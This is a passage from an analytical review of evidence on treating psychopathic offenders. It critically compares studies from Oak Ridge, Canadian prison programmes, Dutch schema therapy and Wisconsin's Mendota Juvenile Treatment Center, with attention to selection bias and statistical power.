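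The 1992 data can't show whether the higher violence came from hostility caused by punishment, higher self-esteem, or differences in release. They also can't rule out that therapy taught psychopathic men to manipulate while making the other patients more considerate. Abuse and the drugs don't explain the results well on their own, but either could have added to the harm if something else in the programme helped the other patients. The disciplinary records slightly favour the punishment explanation, though men who were already the most dangerous would have had much the same records.

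## Results of other treatment for psychopathic adults

If therapy that focuses on feelings makes psychopathic men more violent, the same effect should appear in programs other than Oak Ridge. The two studies that people usually cite as confirmation, one of English prison courses and one of sex offenders in Ontario, give the idea little support. Clinicians have also treated psychopathic adults elsewhere, and researchers have followed some of them for ten years or more.

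### Other therapeutic communities

The closest comparison is the professionally supervised community in Saskatoon. Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood (1990), in *Treating Criminal Psychopaths in a Therapeutic Community Program*, studied 80 men there who were serving sentences of two years or more. They classed men who scored at least 27 on Hare's checklist as psychopathic and those who scored 17 or less as non-psychopathic. They used each man's discharge summary to rate his motivation and improvement from 1 (none) to 4 (substantial).

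The psychopathic men averaged 1.6 for motivation, compared with 2.8 for the non-psychopathic men, and 1.3 for improvement, compared with 2.3. They also left much sooner, after 104 days on average instead of 242, which probably explains some of the difference in improvement but not all of it. Counting from the bottom of the scale, they gained 0.3 points in 104 days and the others gained 1.3 points in 242 days, so they improved a little over half as fast. This calculation is crude, and the ratings depended on what staff had chosen to write about men who may have been hard to like.

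Ogloff and colleagues suspected that the psychopathic men had signed up for administrative reasons and left to avoid having their attitudes challenged. At Oak Ridge, a man who hated the programme usually had to stay. If the harm came from forcing unwilling men through years of treatment, we should not expect to find it in Saskatoon, where the unwilling men were gone in three or four months.

Grendon, an English prison with several therapeutic communities, had similar trouble. Hobson, Shine and Roberts studied how psychopathic prisoners behaved there, and Hecht and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that people with high psychopathy scores attend and cooperate less in such communities. But poor attendance is very different from increased violence after release.

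An older experiment comes closer to testing Oak Ridge's most distinctive feature, the power it gave to patients. In 1964 Craft, Stephenson and Granger compared two units for delinquents aged 13 to 25 whom they considered psychopathic. Patients in one unit met in small therapy groups three times a week and helped run the unit. The other unit had strict, paternal staff. Fourteen months later, the patients from the strict unit had committed fewer offences and were less likely to be back in an institution. There was no untreated group, so, as Hecht and colleagues point out, self-government may have done harm or strictness may have done good. Craft's team also identified psychopathy with a questionnaire scale that has little to do with callousness.

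### What the reviews could settle

Salekin's 2002 review covered 42 studies according to Olver and to Hecht and colleagues, or 44 according to Skeem and colleagues. Therapeutic communities had an average success rate of 25%, compared with 20% for untreated control groups. Treatments of all kinds averaged 62%. Taken literally, these figures mean that therapeutic communities barely help psychopathic people and that most other treatments help a great deal.

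The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. Only eight of the 42 studies had an untreated group, so most of the reported successes can't be compared with what happens without treatment. The largest category, with 17 studies, was psychoanalysis, and 16 of those were case reports, which therapists are less likely to write up when the treatment fails. Only six of the 42 studies appeared after 1980. Many of the rest identified psychopathy loosely, and some counted any juvenile delinquent as psychopathic. Restricting the review to patients scored on the PCL-R lowered the success rate only slightly, to 57%, but that doesn't make up for the missing control groups.

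The studies also defined "success" differently. It could mean fewer convictions, more empathy, more anxiety or a greater capacity for guilt, sometimes as judged by the therapist. These were Barker's goals too. Under some of these definitions, a psychopathic patient who spoke movingly about his victims when he left Oak Ridge could have counted as a success, even if he assaulted somebody a year later. So a high success rate in the review is poor evidence that treatment doesn't make psychopathic people more violent. D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy couldn't settle the question in 2004 partly because of weaknesses like these.

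Salekin, Worley and Grimes did another review in 2010 using the better studies, eight of adults and five of children and adolescents. Most effects were small, and younger patients generally benefited more. According to Hecht and colleagues, none of the eight adult treatments had been designed for psychopathy.

### Psychiatric patients after leaving hospital

One of the largest comparisons of psychopathic people who had more and less treatment involved psychiatric patients rather than prisoners. Skeem and colleagues, who also reviewed the field in 2002, analysed data on 871 patients who had left acute wards in Pennsylvania, Missouri and Massachusetts. The patients were aged 18 to 40, 58% were men, and the most common diagnosis was depression.

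Interviewers tried to see each patient every ten weeks for a year, spoke to a relative or friend, and checked arrest records. They counted a patient as violent if the patient had injured somebody, committed a sexual assault, used a weapon or made a threat with a weapon in hand. This method picks up assaults that nobody reported to the police, and the evaluators of Oak Ridge would have missed those.

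A 12-item screening version of the checklist, scored from 0 to 24, identified 195 patients as at least potentially psychopathic (13 or more), of whom 72 counted as psychopathic (18 or more). Treatment was whatever outpatient care they happened to get, mostly talking therapy with or without medication. The researchers compared patients who attended at least seven sessions in one ten-week period with those who attended six or fewer, and looked at their violence in the next ten weeks. Measuring violence afterwards avoids crediting treatment for peaceful behaviour that came before it.

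Complete data for the first two periods were available for 121 of the 195 patients. Two (6%) of the 34 who attended seven or more sessions were violent in the following ten weeks, compared with 20 (23%) of the 87 who attended fewer. The odds ratio was 4.8, this time in favour of treatment, but the estimate is imprecise because only two patients in the first group were violent (95% interval about 1.1 to 22).

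Patients who keep their appointments differ from those who don't, and those differences, rather than the treatment, may keep them out of trouble. To allow for this, Skeem and colleagues gave each patient a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with their characteristics would attend at least seven sessions. Patients were more likely to attend if they were educated, employed, white or depressed, and less likely if they abused drugs or alcohol. Comparing patients with similar scores adjusts for these characteristics but not for anything the researchers didn't measure. The formula's predictions of who would attend were only 70% accurate.

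After this adjustment, the odds ratio fell from 4.8 to 3.6. Skeem and colleagues call the result statistically significant, but their test statistic (3.31 with one degree of freedom) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The seven-session cutoff also makes the treatment look more effective. In an earlier analysis of the same project, Monahan, Mulvey and others had found that this cutoff for attendance in the first period best predicted violence in the second. The later periods are a fairer test, and the gaps were smaller in them. The rates of violence for patients with few and many sessions were 12.5% and 7.1% in the third period, 15.7% and 7.4% in the fourth, and 11.2% and 12.0% in the fifth. Among the 72 psychopathic patients, those who attended more sessions were less violent in all four comparisons (for example, 8% against 24% in the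 first), though each percentage is based on only a handful of patients.

Skeem and colleagues then tested whether psychopathy changed the effect of treatment, using 624 patients with and without psychopathic traits. They found no significant sign that it did, whether they used the total psychopathy score or only the items on callous and manipulative traits. A test like this can easily miss a moderate difference. The finding that psychopathic patients who had more treatment were less violent is more informative, because the Oak Ridge result would lead us to expect the opposite.

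A few sessions didn't seem to help patients with psychopathic traits. Those who attended one to six were about as violent as those who attended none, whereas in the wider sample even a few sessions were associated with less violence. If that is right, the men who left the Saskatoon community early may have left before treatment could help them.

It is doubtful how far this applies to Oak Ridge. Only 3% of the psychopathic patients had a personality disorder as their main diagnosis, while 39% had a problem with drugs or alcohol and 26% had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Medication and help with drinking could make such people less violent without making them less callous. The analysis also left out patients who spent the period in jail or hospital, who may have been the most dangerous. Skeem and colleagues also suggest that ordinary clinics may see more psychopathic people who are anxious.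 Some theorists trace these people's problems to their upbringing and expect them to respond better to therapy.

### Changing habits and leaving personality alone

Most modern prison programmes follow three principles. Staff give the most treatment to the people most likely to reoffend. They work on what criminologists call criminogenic needs, the changeable things that lead a person to offend, such as criminal friends, drug use and excuses for violence. They also adapt their methods to the person's abilities and motivation.

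Olver describes a two-component model in which Stephen Wong, a researcher in the Saskatoon study, applied these principles to psychopathy. The interpersonal component deals with Factor 1. Staff treat a man's charm, lies and threats as obstacles that could get him thrown out of treatment. They try to contain this behavior, not to make him warm or remorseful. For example, a manipulative man may persuade one therapist to be his advocate against the others, so staff are supposed to consult one another constantly, document their contacts with him and keep a united front. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, patients handled most of this among themselves.

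The criminogenic component deals with Factor 2 and is more or less the ordinary treatment for high-risk offenders. Men practise controlling their anger, handling relationships and staying off drugs, and staff use a risk scale to track whether their habits are changing.

Wong gives two reasons for not targeting Factor 1 in treatment. Older offenders score about as high on it as younger ones, and it predicts violence less well than Factor 2, which drops steeply after about age 40, as crime does. The first reason doesn't rule out treatment, because a trait that doesn't fade with age might still respond to it. The evidence that Factor 1 doesn't fade also comes mostly from comparing men of different ages, not from following the same men. The second reason is stronger, because if the goal is less violence, it makes sense to work on whatever predicts violence best.

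The amount of treatment also differs. Olver puts a high-intensity prison programme at 10 to 15 hours a week for eight or nine months, or about 450 to 500 hours. At 80 hours a week, an Oak Ridge patient would have reached that total in about six weeks and received more than 8,000 hours in two years.

Olver reviews four evaluations of Canadian federal programmes that follow these principles. Clearwater, for sex offenders, and Aggressive Behavioural Control (ABC), for violent men, were both in Saskatoon. The third programme, also for sex offenders, was in Kingston. In the two sex-offender evaluations, the researchers set the cut-off for psychopathy at 25 because raters working only from files tend to underestimate Factor 1 traits.

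| Programme | Men and follow-up | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearwater | 156 men, about 10 years | Psychopathic men who finished and those who dropped out | Violent reoffending was a third lower among those who finished |
| ABC | 152 men, about 5 years | Men whose risk scores improved more and less | Each point of improvement went with about a 10% lower rate of new violence |
| ABC, matched study | 32 treated and 32 untreated psychopathic men | Treated and untreated | Similar reconviction, but treated men received about half as much new prison time |
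| Kingston | 99 men | 20 psychopathic men whose rated risk fell and 22 whose rated risk did not | 30% and 50% were violent again, not a significant difference |

These results are encouraging, but only the matched study compares treated men with untreated ones. In the Clearwater study, 73% of the psychopathic men finished, and those who dropped out were probably more dangerous to begin with. The two comparisons of men who changed more with men who changed less have a similar weakness. A man who is already trying to stop offending will score better at the end of the programme and commit fewer crimes, even if the programme taught him nothing. Hecht and colleagues add that in the ABC study the link between change and reduced violence was weaker after the researchers accounted for callous traits.

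The matched study's comparison favours treatment, because its treated men had all completed the programme, while the untreated group presumably included men who would have dropped out. Even so, the two groups didn't differ noticeably in how many men were reconvicted, how often or how soon. The one clear difference was that the treated men received shorter sentences in total, which the researchers took as a sign that their new crimes were less serious. That is plausible, since judges give longer sentences for worse offences, but this difference was one positive result among several outcomes.

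The matched study does not rule out harm either. If treatment raised violent reoffending from 55% to 77%, as the Oak Ridge figures suggest, a study with 32 men in each group would fail to detect the increase about half the time. The treated men's shorter sentences do make harm less likely, since a programme that made men more violent should have led to longer ones.

These programmes also can't show whether the Oak Ridge researchers were right about empathy, because Wong's model avoids trying to teach it. We would expect ABC to do no harm whether or not empathy therapy is dangerous for psychopathic men. The Canadian results do count against the broader claim that treatment in itself makes these men worse. Olver says there is no evidence of this for appropriate programmes. Olver co-wrote many of the studies and so is hardly a neutral judge, but nothing in the record contradicts the statement.

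In 2019 Sewall and Olver published a larger analysis of 302 men from Clearwater. Olver reports that improvement in treatment was again linked to less reoffending in this cohort. In a review of the difficulties of treating psychopathic men, Olver and Riemer cite the same analysis as finding that these men improve less. The two findings are compatible, because psychopathic men may change less on average while those who do change may still become less dangerous.

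Treatment results may also depend on the type of psychopathic offender. Sewall and Olver (2018), in *Sexual offender treatment outcomes among psychopathy subtypes*, divided psychopathic sex offenders into "classic" and "aggressive" variants by their pattern of PCL-R scores. Improvement in treatment was associated with a lower rate of violent reoffending in the aggressive group but not in the classic group. If this finding holds up, the optimistic results may come mostly from one type of psychopathic offender.

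New Zealand's High-Risk Personality Programme was built specifically for male prisoners with high psychopathy scores. Nick Wilson, who interviewed the 14 psychopathic men who had stayed out of prison, developed it with Armon Tamatea. It aims to reduce serious violence by targeting emotional outbursts and hostile behaviour. *Can psychopaths be cured?*, by Hissey, Buurmans and colleagues, reports that staff gave 80% of participants a lower risk rating afterwards. The results for reoffending were mixed, but new crimes were less frequent and less serious. Tamatea co-wrote the article, which gives no comparison group. Still, the pattern resembles the ABC result, where psychopathic men went on offending but seemed to do less damage.

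### Therapy aimed at the personality

Not everyone accepts that psychopathic personality is fixed. Schema therapy, which several Dutch forensic hospitals use, traces personality disorders to patterns learned in childhood, often through abuse. The therapist tries to supply, within limits, some of the care the patient missed as a child, and uses role-play and similar exercises to bring up feelings the patient usually avoids. Schema therapy is far closer than Wong's model to what Barker was attempting, but a trained professional treats each patient individually over several years.

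*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* describes one Dutch patient, a victim of extreme abuse as a child, whose PCL-R score fell from 27 to 14 after four years of this therapy. His score for shallow emotion and lack of remorse fell from 7 to 1, out of a possible 8. If the scores are accurate, he changed in a way that the pessimists thought impossible. But four years with an attentive therapist also gave him time to learn what remorse looks like, and the raters couldn't observe his feelings directly. The case report doesn't show how common such patients are.

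Bernstein and colleagues ran the randomised trial that this field had lacked. They assigned 103 violent offenders with personality disorders, in eight Dutch high-security hospitals, to three years of schema therapy or the usual treatment. Both groups improved, but the men in schema therapy saw their symptoms improve somewhat faster and earned leave outside the hospital somewhat sooner. Randomisation makes it much harder to attribute these differences to which men chose therapy. But the trial recruited men for personality disorders in general, not for psychopathy, and earning leave isn't the same as staying out of trouble after release. At Oak Ridge, psychopathic patients were as likely as others to get early recommendations for release.

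*The Effectiveness of Schema Therapy in Individuals Who Committed Crimes* (Sousa, Gouveia and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies of offenders in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about psychopathic men.

### Evaluations since 2024

The Canadian group has continued to follow treated sex offenders. In *Therapeutic and risk relevance of psychopathy and general criminal attitude change*, Augustyn and Olver (2024) followed 212 men for an average of almost 13 years after release. The men had completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to crime during the programme. Those whose attitudes improved, especially those who became less inclined to excuse lawbreaking, committed fewer violent and other offences, even after Augustyn and Olver accounted for their PCL-R scores.

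This is a little surprising, because a deceitful man can tick whatever answers he likes, and if psychopathic men were mostly faking their improvement, it shouldn't have predicted anything. But the result doesn't show that the programme caused the improvement, because every man in the study had been in the programme, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

England and Wales are replacing several older prison and probation courses with a single programme called Building Choices. It teaches offenders to manage their emotions, relationships and everyday problems, and it focuses more on their future than on their past offences. The moderate version has 21 group sessions and five individual ones, and the high-intensity version has 46 group sessions and six individual ones. Some psychopathic offenders will presumably end up in the programme, though it isn't specifically for them.

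The evidence so far comes from a small trial run in 2023. Love, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Generation of Accredited Offending Behaviour Programmes*, report that 78 people started and 53 (68%) finished. Staff and participants mostly liked the programme, and scores on its own measure of progress rose. The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't cover reoffending. Such scores also need checking against later convictions, because Barbaree's follow-up of Ontario sex offenders showed that good behaviour in treatment can fail to predict reoffending. Some facilitators worried that the course included too little work on specific offences, such as violence against partners.

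According to the Ministry of Justice's *Building Choices* (2025), the prison and probation service has since accredited the programme for national use. In May 2026, while the programme was rolling out, Sturrock and Love's *Using a test and learn approach to developing and evaluating Building Choices* still presented the original test. The programme may therefore reach thousands of offenders before anyone knows whether it reduces crime. Finding out whether psychopathic participants respond differently would also require scoring participants for psychopathy.

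*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, a 2026 review, notes that many reviews of violence programmes don't consider psychopathy or personality disorders. If a programme helped most offenders but harmed a psychopathic minority, such reviews would report a modest average benefit.

### The case for remaining pessimistic

In 2006 Harris and Rice wrote that "no effective interventions yet exist for psychopaths". They objected that many studies in Salekin's review had no control group, used doubtful measures of psychopathy or relied on therapists' opinions of whether treatment had worked. Those criticisms are fair. The later Canadian studies measure psychopathy properly and count new offences, but most still lack an untreated group.

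Hecht and colleagues came to a similar view of the evidence in 2018, though with a different emphasis. They distinguish invalidated treatments, which researchers have tested and found useless, from unvalidated treatments, which nobody has tested properly. Treatments for psychopathy are unvalidated. On this view, anyone who claims that a treatment works must still show that it does, but a clinician has no grounds for turning a patient away as hopeless.

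Some clinicians did turn patients away, which made the evidence worse. In 1997 Hughes, Hogue and colleagues reported good progress in nine psychopathic patients at a secure hospital that didn't admit anyone who scored above 30. They justified the limit partly by citing the Oak Ridge and Saskatoon results. Severe cases were excluded partly because they were believed not to respond to treatment, so the study couldn't test that belief. Even among the nine, patients with more manipulative and callous traits improved less.

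The case for pessimism is strongest on personality. Under Wong's model, staff shouldn't expect to change Factor 1, and the best evidence that anyone has changed it in a man with a high PCL-R score is a single case. Nobody has shown that treatment can give a callous man a conscience. There is better evidence that it can get him to hurt fewer people, though most of that evidence comes from comparing men who were all treated.

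Harris and Rice's other claim, that some treatments make psychopathic people more dangerous, has held up less well. Apart from Oak Ridge, its main support is the English prison study, where vocational courses seemed as harmful as therapy. Harm from treatment isn't limited to psychopathic men either. Lösel, Link and Carl (2026) note in *Social‐Therapeutic Custodial Treatment of Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offences* that prison programmes for sex offenders in general have often had small effects and sometimes negative ones.

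A proper test for harm would need far fewer men than a proper test for benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violent reoffending from 55% to 45%, researchers would need about 390 psychopathic men in each group, but they would need only about 70 to detect a rise from 55% to 77%. Lösel and colleagues had reoffending data on 710 treated and 535 untreated men from German prisons. If 15 to 25% of them were psychopathic, as Olver estimates for prisoners, the sample would include about 190 to 310 psychopathic men. That is too few to detect a ten-point benefit reliably, but enough to detect harm as large as that found at Oak Ridge.

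## Mendota's decompression model for violent boys

Some of the best evidence that treatment can make callous people less violent comes from teenagers. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Madison, Wisconsin, takes boys aged 12 to 17 whom the state's juvenile prisons can't control. The psychologists Michael Caldwell and Gregory Van Rybroek opened it in 1995, and they and their staff have done nearly all the research on it. Roughly half the boys had killed or seriously injured somebody before they arrived, according to Psychotherapy Networker's *Sympathy For The Devil* (2013), a reporter's account of two days there.

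### How punishment breeds defiance

The centre's method starts from the idea that punishment makes some boys worse. A boy breaks a rule and staff punish him. He takes this as one more sign that adults are against him, so he breaks another rule, and they punish him harder. Each punishment also takes away something, such as classes, exercise or company, which leaves him less to lose by misbehaving again. Some boys came to Mendota after as much as three months in solitary confinement, with an hour or two a day outside their cells, so staff had hardly anything left to threaten them with.

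The criminologist Lawrence Sherman described this cycle in 1993, in a theory of why punishment sometimes increases crime. Caldwell and Van Rybroek call a boy stuck in it "compressed". Their treatment is called "decompression", after the way divers surface in stages. Staff keep offering him friendly contact and relax security step by step as his behaviour allows. Therapy can begin once he has stopped fighting them.

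Van Rybroek also used the method with adults at the state mental hospital next door. One patient, who had recently lost a leg, screamed and threw things at anyone who entered his room. Van Rybroek began by standing silently in the doorway. Later he read aloud from the sports pages, and after several weeks he was sitting by the bed. The man eventually came out of his room on crutches and talked to people.

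In 1988, Van Rybroek, Craig Monroe and Gary J. Maier had written about decompressing aggressive patients. Maier is almost certainly the psychiatrist who ran the Oak Ridge unit after Barker and injected patients there with LSD. If so, he worked in one of the most coercive programmes on record before helping to develop a method for using less coercion.

### Life on the unit

Wisconsin's health department, not its prison service, runs the centre. A psychiatric nurse manages it day to day, a job that experienced security staff usually do elsewhere. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's catalogue of evaluated programmes, each unit has about 15 boys in single rooms, with a psychologist, a social worker and a half-time psychiatrist for every 20 boys. The catalogue lists conventional institutions as having 50 boys to a unit in shared rooms, with one psychologist for about 75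 boys and one social worker for about 40.

Boys often arrived in handcuffs and ankle chains, and some wore masks to stop them spitting. Staff tried to outlast this hostility. In The Atlantic's *When Your Child Is a Psychopath* (2017), Caldwell described a boy who squirted urine or faeces through his door whenever a technician checked on him. The technicians dodged it, came back 20 minutes later and kept this up for days. They expected him to get tired eventually, so that one of them could have a friendly moment with him.

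Staff rate each boy's behaviour twice a day, and the points he earns decide his privileges the next day. A good day can earn him video games, snacks or a radio in his room, and a run of good days gets him into clubs with better rewards. Penalties last one day, according to slides by the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center, so a boy who loses his privileges can start earning them back almost at once. The staff rely on rewards because they think callous boys care little about punishment but a good deal about prizes such as basketball cards, which a boy can want without feeling anything for other people.

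Serious offences still lead to confinement, but staff can shorten it. When a 14-year-old threatened to kill another boy, his third serious offence in two months, the state's rules called for six days locked in his cell for 22 hours a day. His supervisor cut this to three days because the boy had admitted what he did and had been improving.

The boys also go to school and have individual therapy, and most take psychiatric medication. Group sessions deal with anger, drugs and sexual offending. The National Gang Center's *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center* also lists Aggression Replacement Training, a course in social skills, anger control and moral reasoning. A boy who acts out gets extra therapy along with tighter security. Staff also work on family relationships or look for a relative who will take the boy in. They found an aunt for Tyler, a 14-year-old whose robbery victim had died within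 the month.

In its slides, the centre advises anyone who wants to copy it to tolerate bad behaviour long enough for treatment to take effect. In the published studies, boys stayed for an average of 21 to 51 weeks. In the first year, boys' attacks sent 36 employees to emergency rooms. Van Rybroek hired more technicians and bought padded uniforms, and in 2007, after two riots in 48 hours, he allowed supervisors to carry pepper spray. By 2013 they had used it 119 times in four years. Mendota is still a maximum-security institution, but its staff use force for safety, not to change anyone's personality.

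### What the boys did after release

In 2001 Caldwell and Van Rybroek reported the first test, which covered only 30 boys. Ten had received decompression, ten similar boys had received ordinary mental health treatment, and ten had only been assessed before moving to the usual juvenile corrections services. Within two years, one boy in the decompression group had reoffended, compared with two in the ordinary treatment group and seven in the assessment-only group. Treatment of some kind probably helped, but a difference of one boy is too small to show that decompression worked better than ordinary treatment.

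In a larger 2005 study, Caldwell and Van Rybroek compared 101 boys whom Mendota had treated until staff recommended their release with 147 who had stayed only briefly, for assessment or to calm down, and then gone back to a juvenile prison. They counted criminal charges over an average of about four and a half years. The treated boys went longer before a felony or a violent offence, though not before a misdemeanour.

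The paper reports that 23% of the treated boys and 44% of the others committed violent offenses. The Atlantic later reported 36% and 60% for the same 248 boys. A longer follow-up or a broader definition of violence would raise both rates. But either pair gives an odds ratio a little under 0.4, so the treated boys' odds of violence were less than half those of the others.

*Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders with Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) is the study closest to the Oak Ridge question. It covers 141 boys who scored high on the youth version of Hare's checklist, averaging above 27 out of 40. Mendota had treated 56 of them, and the other 85 had received the usual services in juvenile prisons. Within two years of release, about a fifth of the treated boys and half of the others had been involved in violence, an odds ratio of about 0.25 (95% interval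 roughly 0.1 to 0.55). The equivalent odds ratio for psychopathic men at Oak Ridge was 2.7.

The two groups did not differ noticeably in overall offending. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that lesser crimes depend more on a boy's circumstances than on his personality. The Oak Ridge result for psychopathic men was also limited to violence, though there the treated men were more violent. The Atlantic's figures for the 2005 sample fit Caldwell's explanation less well, with general reoffending at 64% for treated boys and 97% for the others.

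The most quoted result is that, over the four and a half years, boys in the comparison group killed 16 people and boys in the treated group killed nobody. If 16 different boys were responsible and treatment made no difference, the chance that all of them would be in the comparison group is about 1 in 6,000. But one boy may kill several people, and several boys may take part in one killing. If only eight boys were responsible, the chance would be about 1 in 70. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but this result is subject to the same doubts about how the groups were formed as the others.

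Mendota costs about twice as much per day as an ordinary juvenile institution. Caldwell, Vitacco and Van Rybroek (2006), in *Are Violent Delinquents Worth Treating?*, matched 101 treated boys with 101 others and added up the costs of treatment, arrest, prosecution and defence. The treated boys got out earlier, which kept the extra cost to about $7,000 each. The savings from less crime came to about $50,000 per boy, for a net return of $43,375, or a little over seven dollars saved for each extra dollar spent. The programme would therefore have paid for itself even if treatment had caused only a seventh of those savings. The calculation left out what the crimes cost the victims.

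### Changes during treatment

Three later studies examined the boys' time at Mendota. In *Evidence of Treatment Progress and Therapeutic Outcomes Among Adolescents With Psychopathic Features*, Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues (2007) tracked 86 boys using daily behaviour ratings and a count of incidents that needed security staff. Boys with higher psychopathy scores behaved worse on arrival, but by the end psychopathy scores no longer predicted behaviour and only the length of treatment did. A boy's final behaviour, rather than his psychopathy score at admission, predicted his violence over the next four years.

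In Barbaree's follow-up of Ontario sex offenders, by contrast, good behaviour in treatment did not predict reoffending. The difference may be in what the staff measured. A man can fake motivation with a therapist for an hour a week, but it is much harder to fake good conduct all day for months, and a boy who manages it has at least practised behaving well.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Juvenile prisons sent boys to Mendota when their behaviour was at its worst, so many would have calmed down somewhat anyway. Boys who stayed longer also had more time to grow up.

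*Treatment-Related Changes in Behavioral Outcomes of Psychopathy Facets* (2011) divides the checklist into four parts. Boys with high scores on the interpersonal part, which covers traits such as charm and lying, caused the most trouble on arrival and improved the most. In the English prison study, manipulative and callous men who took courses did worse than similar men who didn't. The boys may have improved partly because they had more room to improve. A points system may also suit a manipulative boy because he can see exactly what he will get for behaving.

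*Treatment-Related Changes in Psychopathy Features and Behavior in Adolescent Offenders* (Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) reports on 127 boys who filled in a questionnaire about their own traits on admission and every 90 days afterwards. Among the 77 who completed it at least three times, scores for callousness, narcissism and impulsivity all fell. Boys whose scores changed more also behaved better. But the boys knew that staff wanted them to change, and the study had no untreated group.

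### Why the treated boys may have differed

The boys weren't randomly assigned. Juvenile prison staff sent boys to Mendota and decided which to take back, usually those they thought could benefit from the ordinary services. Caldwell and Van Rybroek therefore regard the treated boys as the harder cases, which would mean that the studies understate the benefit. But the two groups in the 2005 study didn't differ significantly on any clinical or criminal characteristic the researchers recorded, so if the treated boys were harder to handle, the files don't show it.

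The 2005 study is also biased in the other direction, because its treated group consisted of boys who had stayed until staff recommended their release. A boy who seriously injured an employee had to go to an adult prison, so he presumably would not be in that group. The Canadian comparisons of men who finished treatment with men who dropped out have the same problem.

The Atlantic's figures imply that about 36 of the 101 treated boys and 88 of the 147 others were violent. If 29 of those 88 had actually begun treatment and failed, counting them as treated would make the rates equal, at 50% each. That would be a lot of misclassified failures among boys who had supposedly come only briefly, so this bias probably can't explain the whole result, though it could explain some of it.

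The researchers tried to correct for selection with propensity scores, the method Skeem and colleagues used for psychiatric patients. The scores used factors such as age at first arrest, symptoms of conduct disorder, school achievement and charges for crimes against people. They couldn't account for anything nobody had recorded, such as whether a boy had begun to trust somebody or had an aunt who would take him in.

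In the 2006 sample, 72% of the comparison boys and 41% of the treated boys were African American. The 2005 groups differed by about 20 points, probably in the same direction. (CrimeSolutions lists the larger share for the treated boys, but its overall figure of 51% fits only if the comparison boys had the larger share.) Both studies used criminal charges as the outcome, so if police and prosecutors were quicker to charge Black teenagers for the same behaviour, the comparison boys would have collected more charges even if Mendota's treatment had no effect.

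The 2006 study also used a Wisconsin database, so it would miss charges in other states. One former patient, whom The Atlantic calls Carl, moved to California and later pleaded guilty there to assault and battery. Missing charges would affect the comparison only if treated boys were more likely to leave Wisconsin.

Finally, Caldwell and Van Rybroek evaluated their own programme. This is less worrying because the outcomes came from court records rather than therapists' opinions, and Caldwell says they spent two years looking for errors because the results seemed too good. The 2006 paper also had two co-authors from outside the centre, Jennifer Skeem and Randall Salekin. But having a stake in the programme could still have influenced the many small decisions about whom to count as treated and how to analyse the data, and nobody without such a stake seems to have repeated the work.

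### One institution so far

CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising". The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness at Penn State doesn't yet, and asks for at least one well-designed study showing benefits that last six months or more. Mendota's follow-ups are far longer than that, so the objection must be to their design.

By 2010 four other institutions had adopted the programme, three in Wisconsin and one in Oregon. One was a girls' school. About 100 adults had received the treatment by then. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, published in January 2026, found no test of the approach in an independent sample outside Mendota. The programme is difficult to copy. A federal registry of treatments criticised Mendota for having no tools to check whether other sites were following the method. Van Rybroek told Psychotherapy Networker that the world wants "a cookie-cutter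 guide, and we don't have one". He credits a combination of things, including the centre's history and leadership, which no other institution can copy.

Wisconsin decided to expand the centre anyway. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services announced a $65.9 million project that would admit girls for the first time (*Groundbreaking Launches Construction Phase of Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center Expansion and Renovation*). The expansion was expected to include 20 beds for girls and be completed in early 2025 (Daily Reporter, 2022). The centre would grow from 29 beds to 93, and from about 1.7 staff per bed to 2.9, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center Staffing and Funding for Expansion*.

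The published results come from when the centre was small and run by its founders. A centre three times the size, with many new employees, could get different results even with more staff per bed, so the expansion needs its own evaluation.

### Mendota and Oak Ridge compared

| | Oak Ridge | Mendota |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly men, with some teenagers | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
| Who held power | Largely other patients | Nurses, psychologists and technicians |
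| Coercion | Part of the therapy, including drugs, wrist straps and enforced stillness | Locked cells, shackles and pepper spray, for safety |
| What staff or patients rewarded | Openness, apparent insight and obedience, mainly with a better chance of release | Good behaviour, with privileges the next day and sometimes earlier release |
| What the programme taught | Honest communication and feeling for others | Anger control, social skills, schoolwork and the value of keeping rules |
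| Supervision | Three nurses for 150 patients, plus attendants | About one staff member for every three boys |
| Violence after release among high scorers | 77% of treated and 55% of untreated men, over about ten years | About 20% of treated and 50% of comparison boys, within two years |

Of the differences between Oak Ridge and Mendota, punishment best fits the other evidence. One slip in Oak Ridge's disciplinary programme could set a man back weeks, whereas a boy at Mendota can begin again the next day. Polaschek thinks punishment makes psychopathic prisoners more hostile. If so, we would expect Oak Ridge to make such men worse and Mendota to help. Boys at Mendota also couldn't order each other's punishments or drugs, so an aggressive boy had less chance to get used to controlling people.

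The two programmes also rewarded different things. An Oak Ridge patient could get ahead by talking as if he had changed, whereas a Mendota boy has to go a day without hitting anyone, so being a good liar helps him much less.

Age could matter as much as any of this. The Atlantic cites estimates that four in five children with callous traits don't grow up to be psychopaths. *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses* raises a related worry that some traits on the youth checklist, such as self-centredness and risk-taking, may be normal in adolescence. Tyler's case shows how a score can mislead. When he arrived, he described his mother's brain surgery with so little emotion that the intake worker thought he lacked empathy. His therapists later learned that his stepfather used to beat him and his mother had rarely been at home, and they doubted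 he had ever had much chance to learn to show feelings. Some high-scoring boys may be far more able to change than men with the same score.

The comparison groups differed too. Both sets of researchers compared treated offenders with offenders who went to prison, but the Wisconsin comparison boys went back to a system that had kept some of them in solitary for months. If that made them more violent, part of Mendota's apparent benefit came from sparing the treated boys that harm. The programme would still be worth having, but its results would look weaker compared with those of a better prison.

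With so many differences, the comparison can't show what teaching empathy does. Mendota's staff also try to help boys understand how people deal with one another, teach them social skills and form warm relationships with them. If learning about other people were enough to make a callous person more dangerous, we would expect some sign of it in the 56 high-scoring boys whom Mendota treated, but they were less violent than the others. However, the lessons came with close supervision, quick rewards and constant adult company, any of which could have outweighed a harmful effect.

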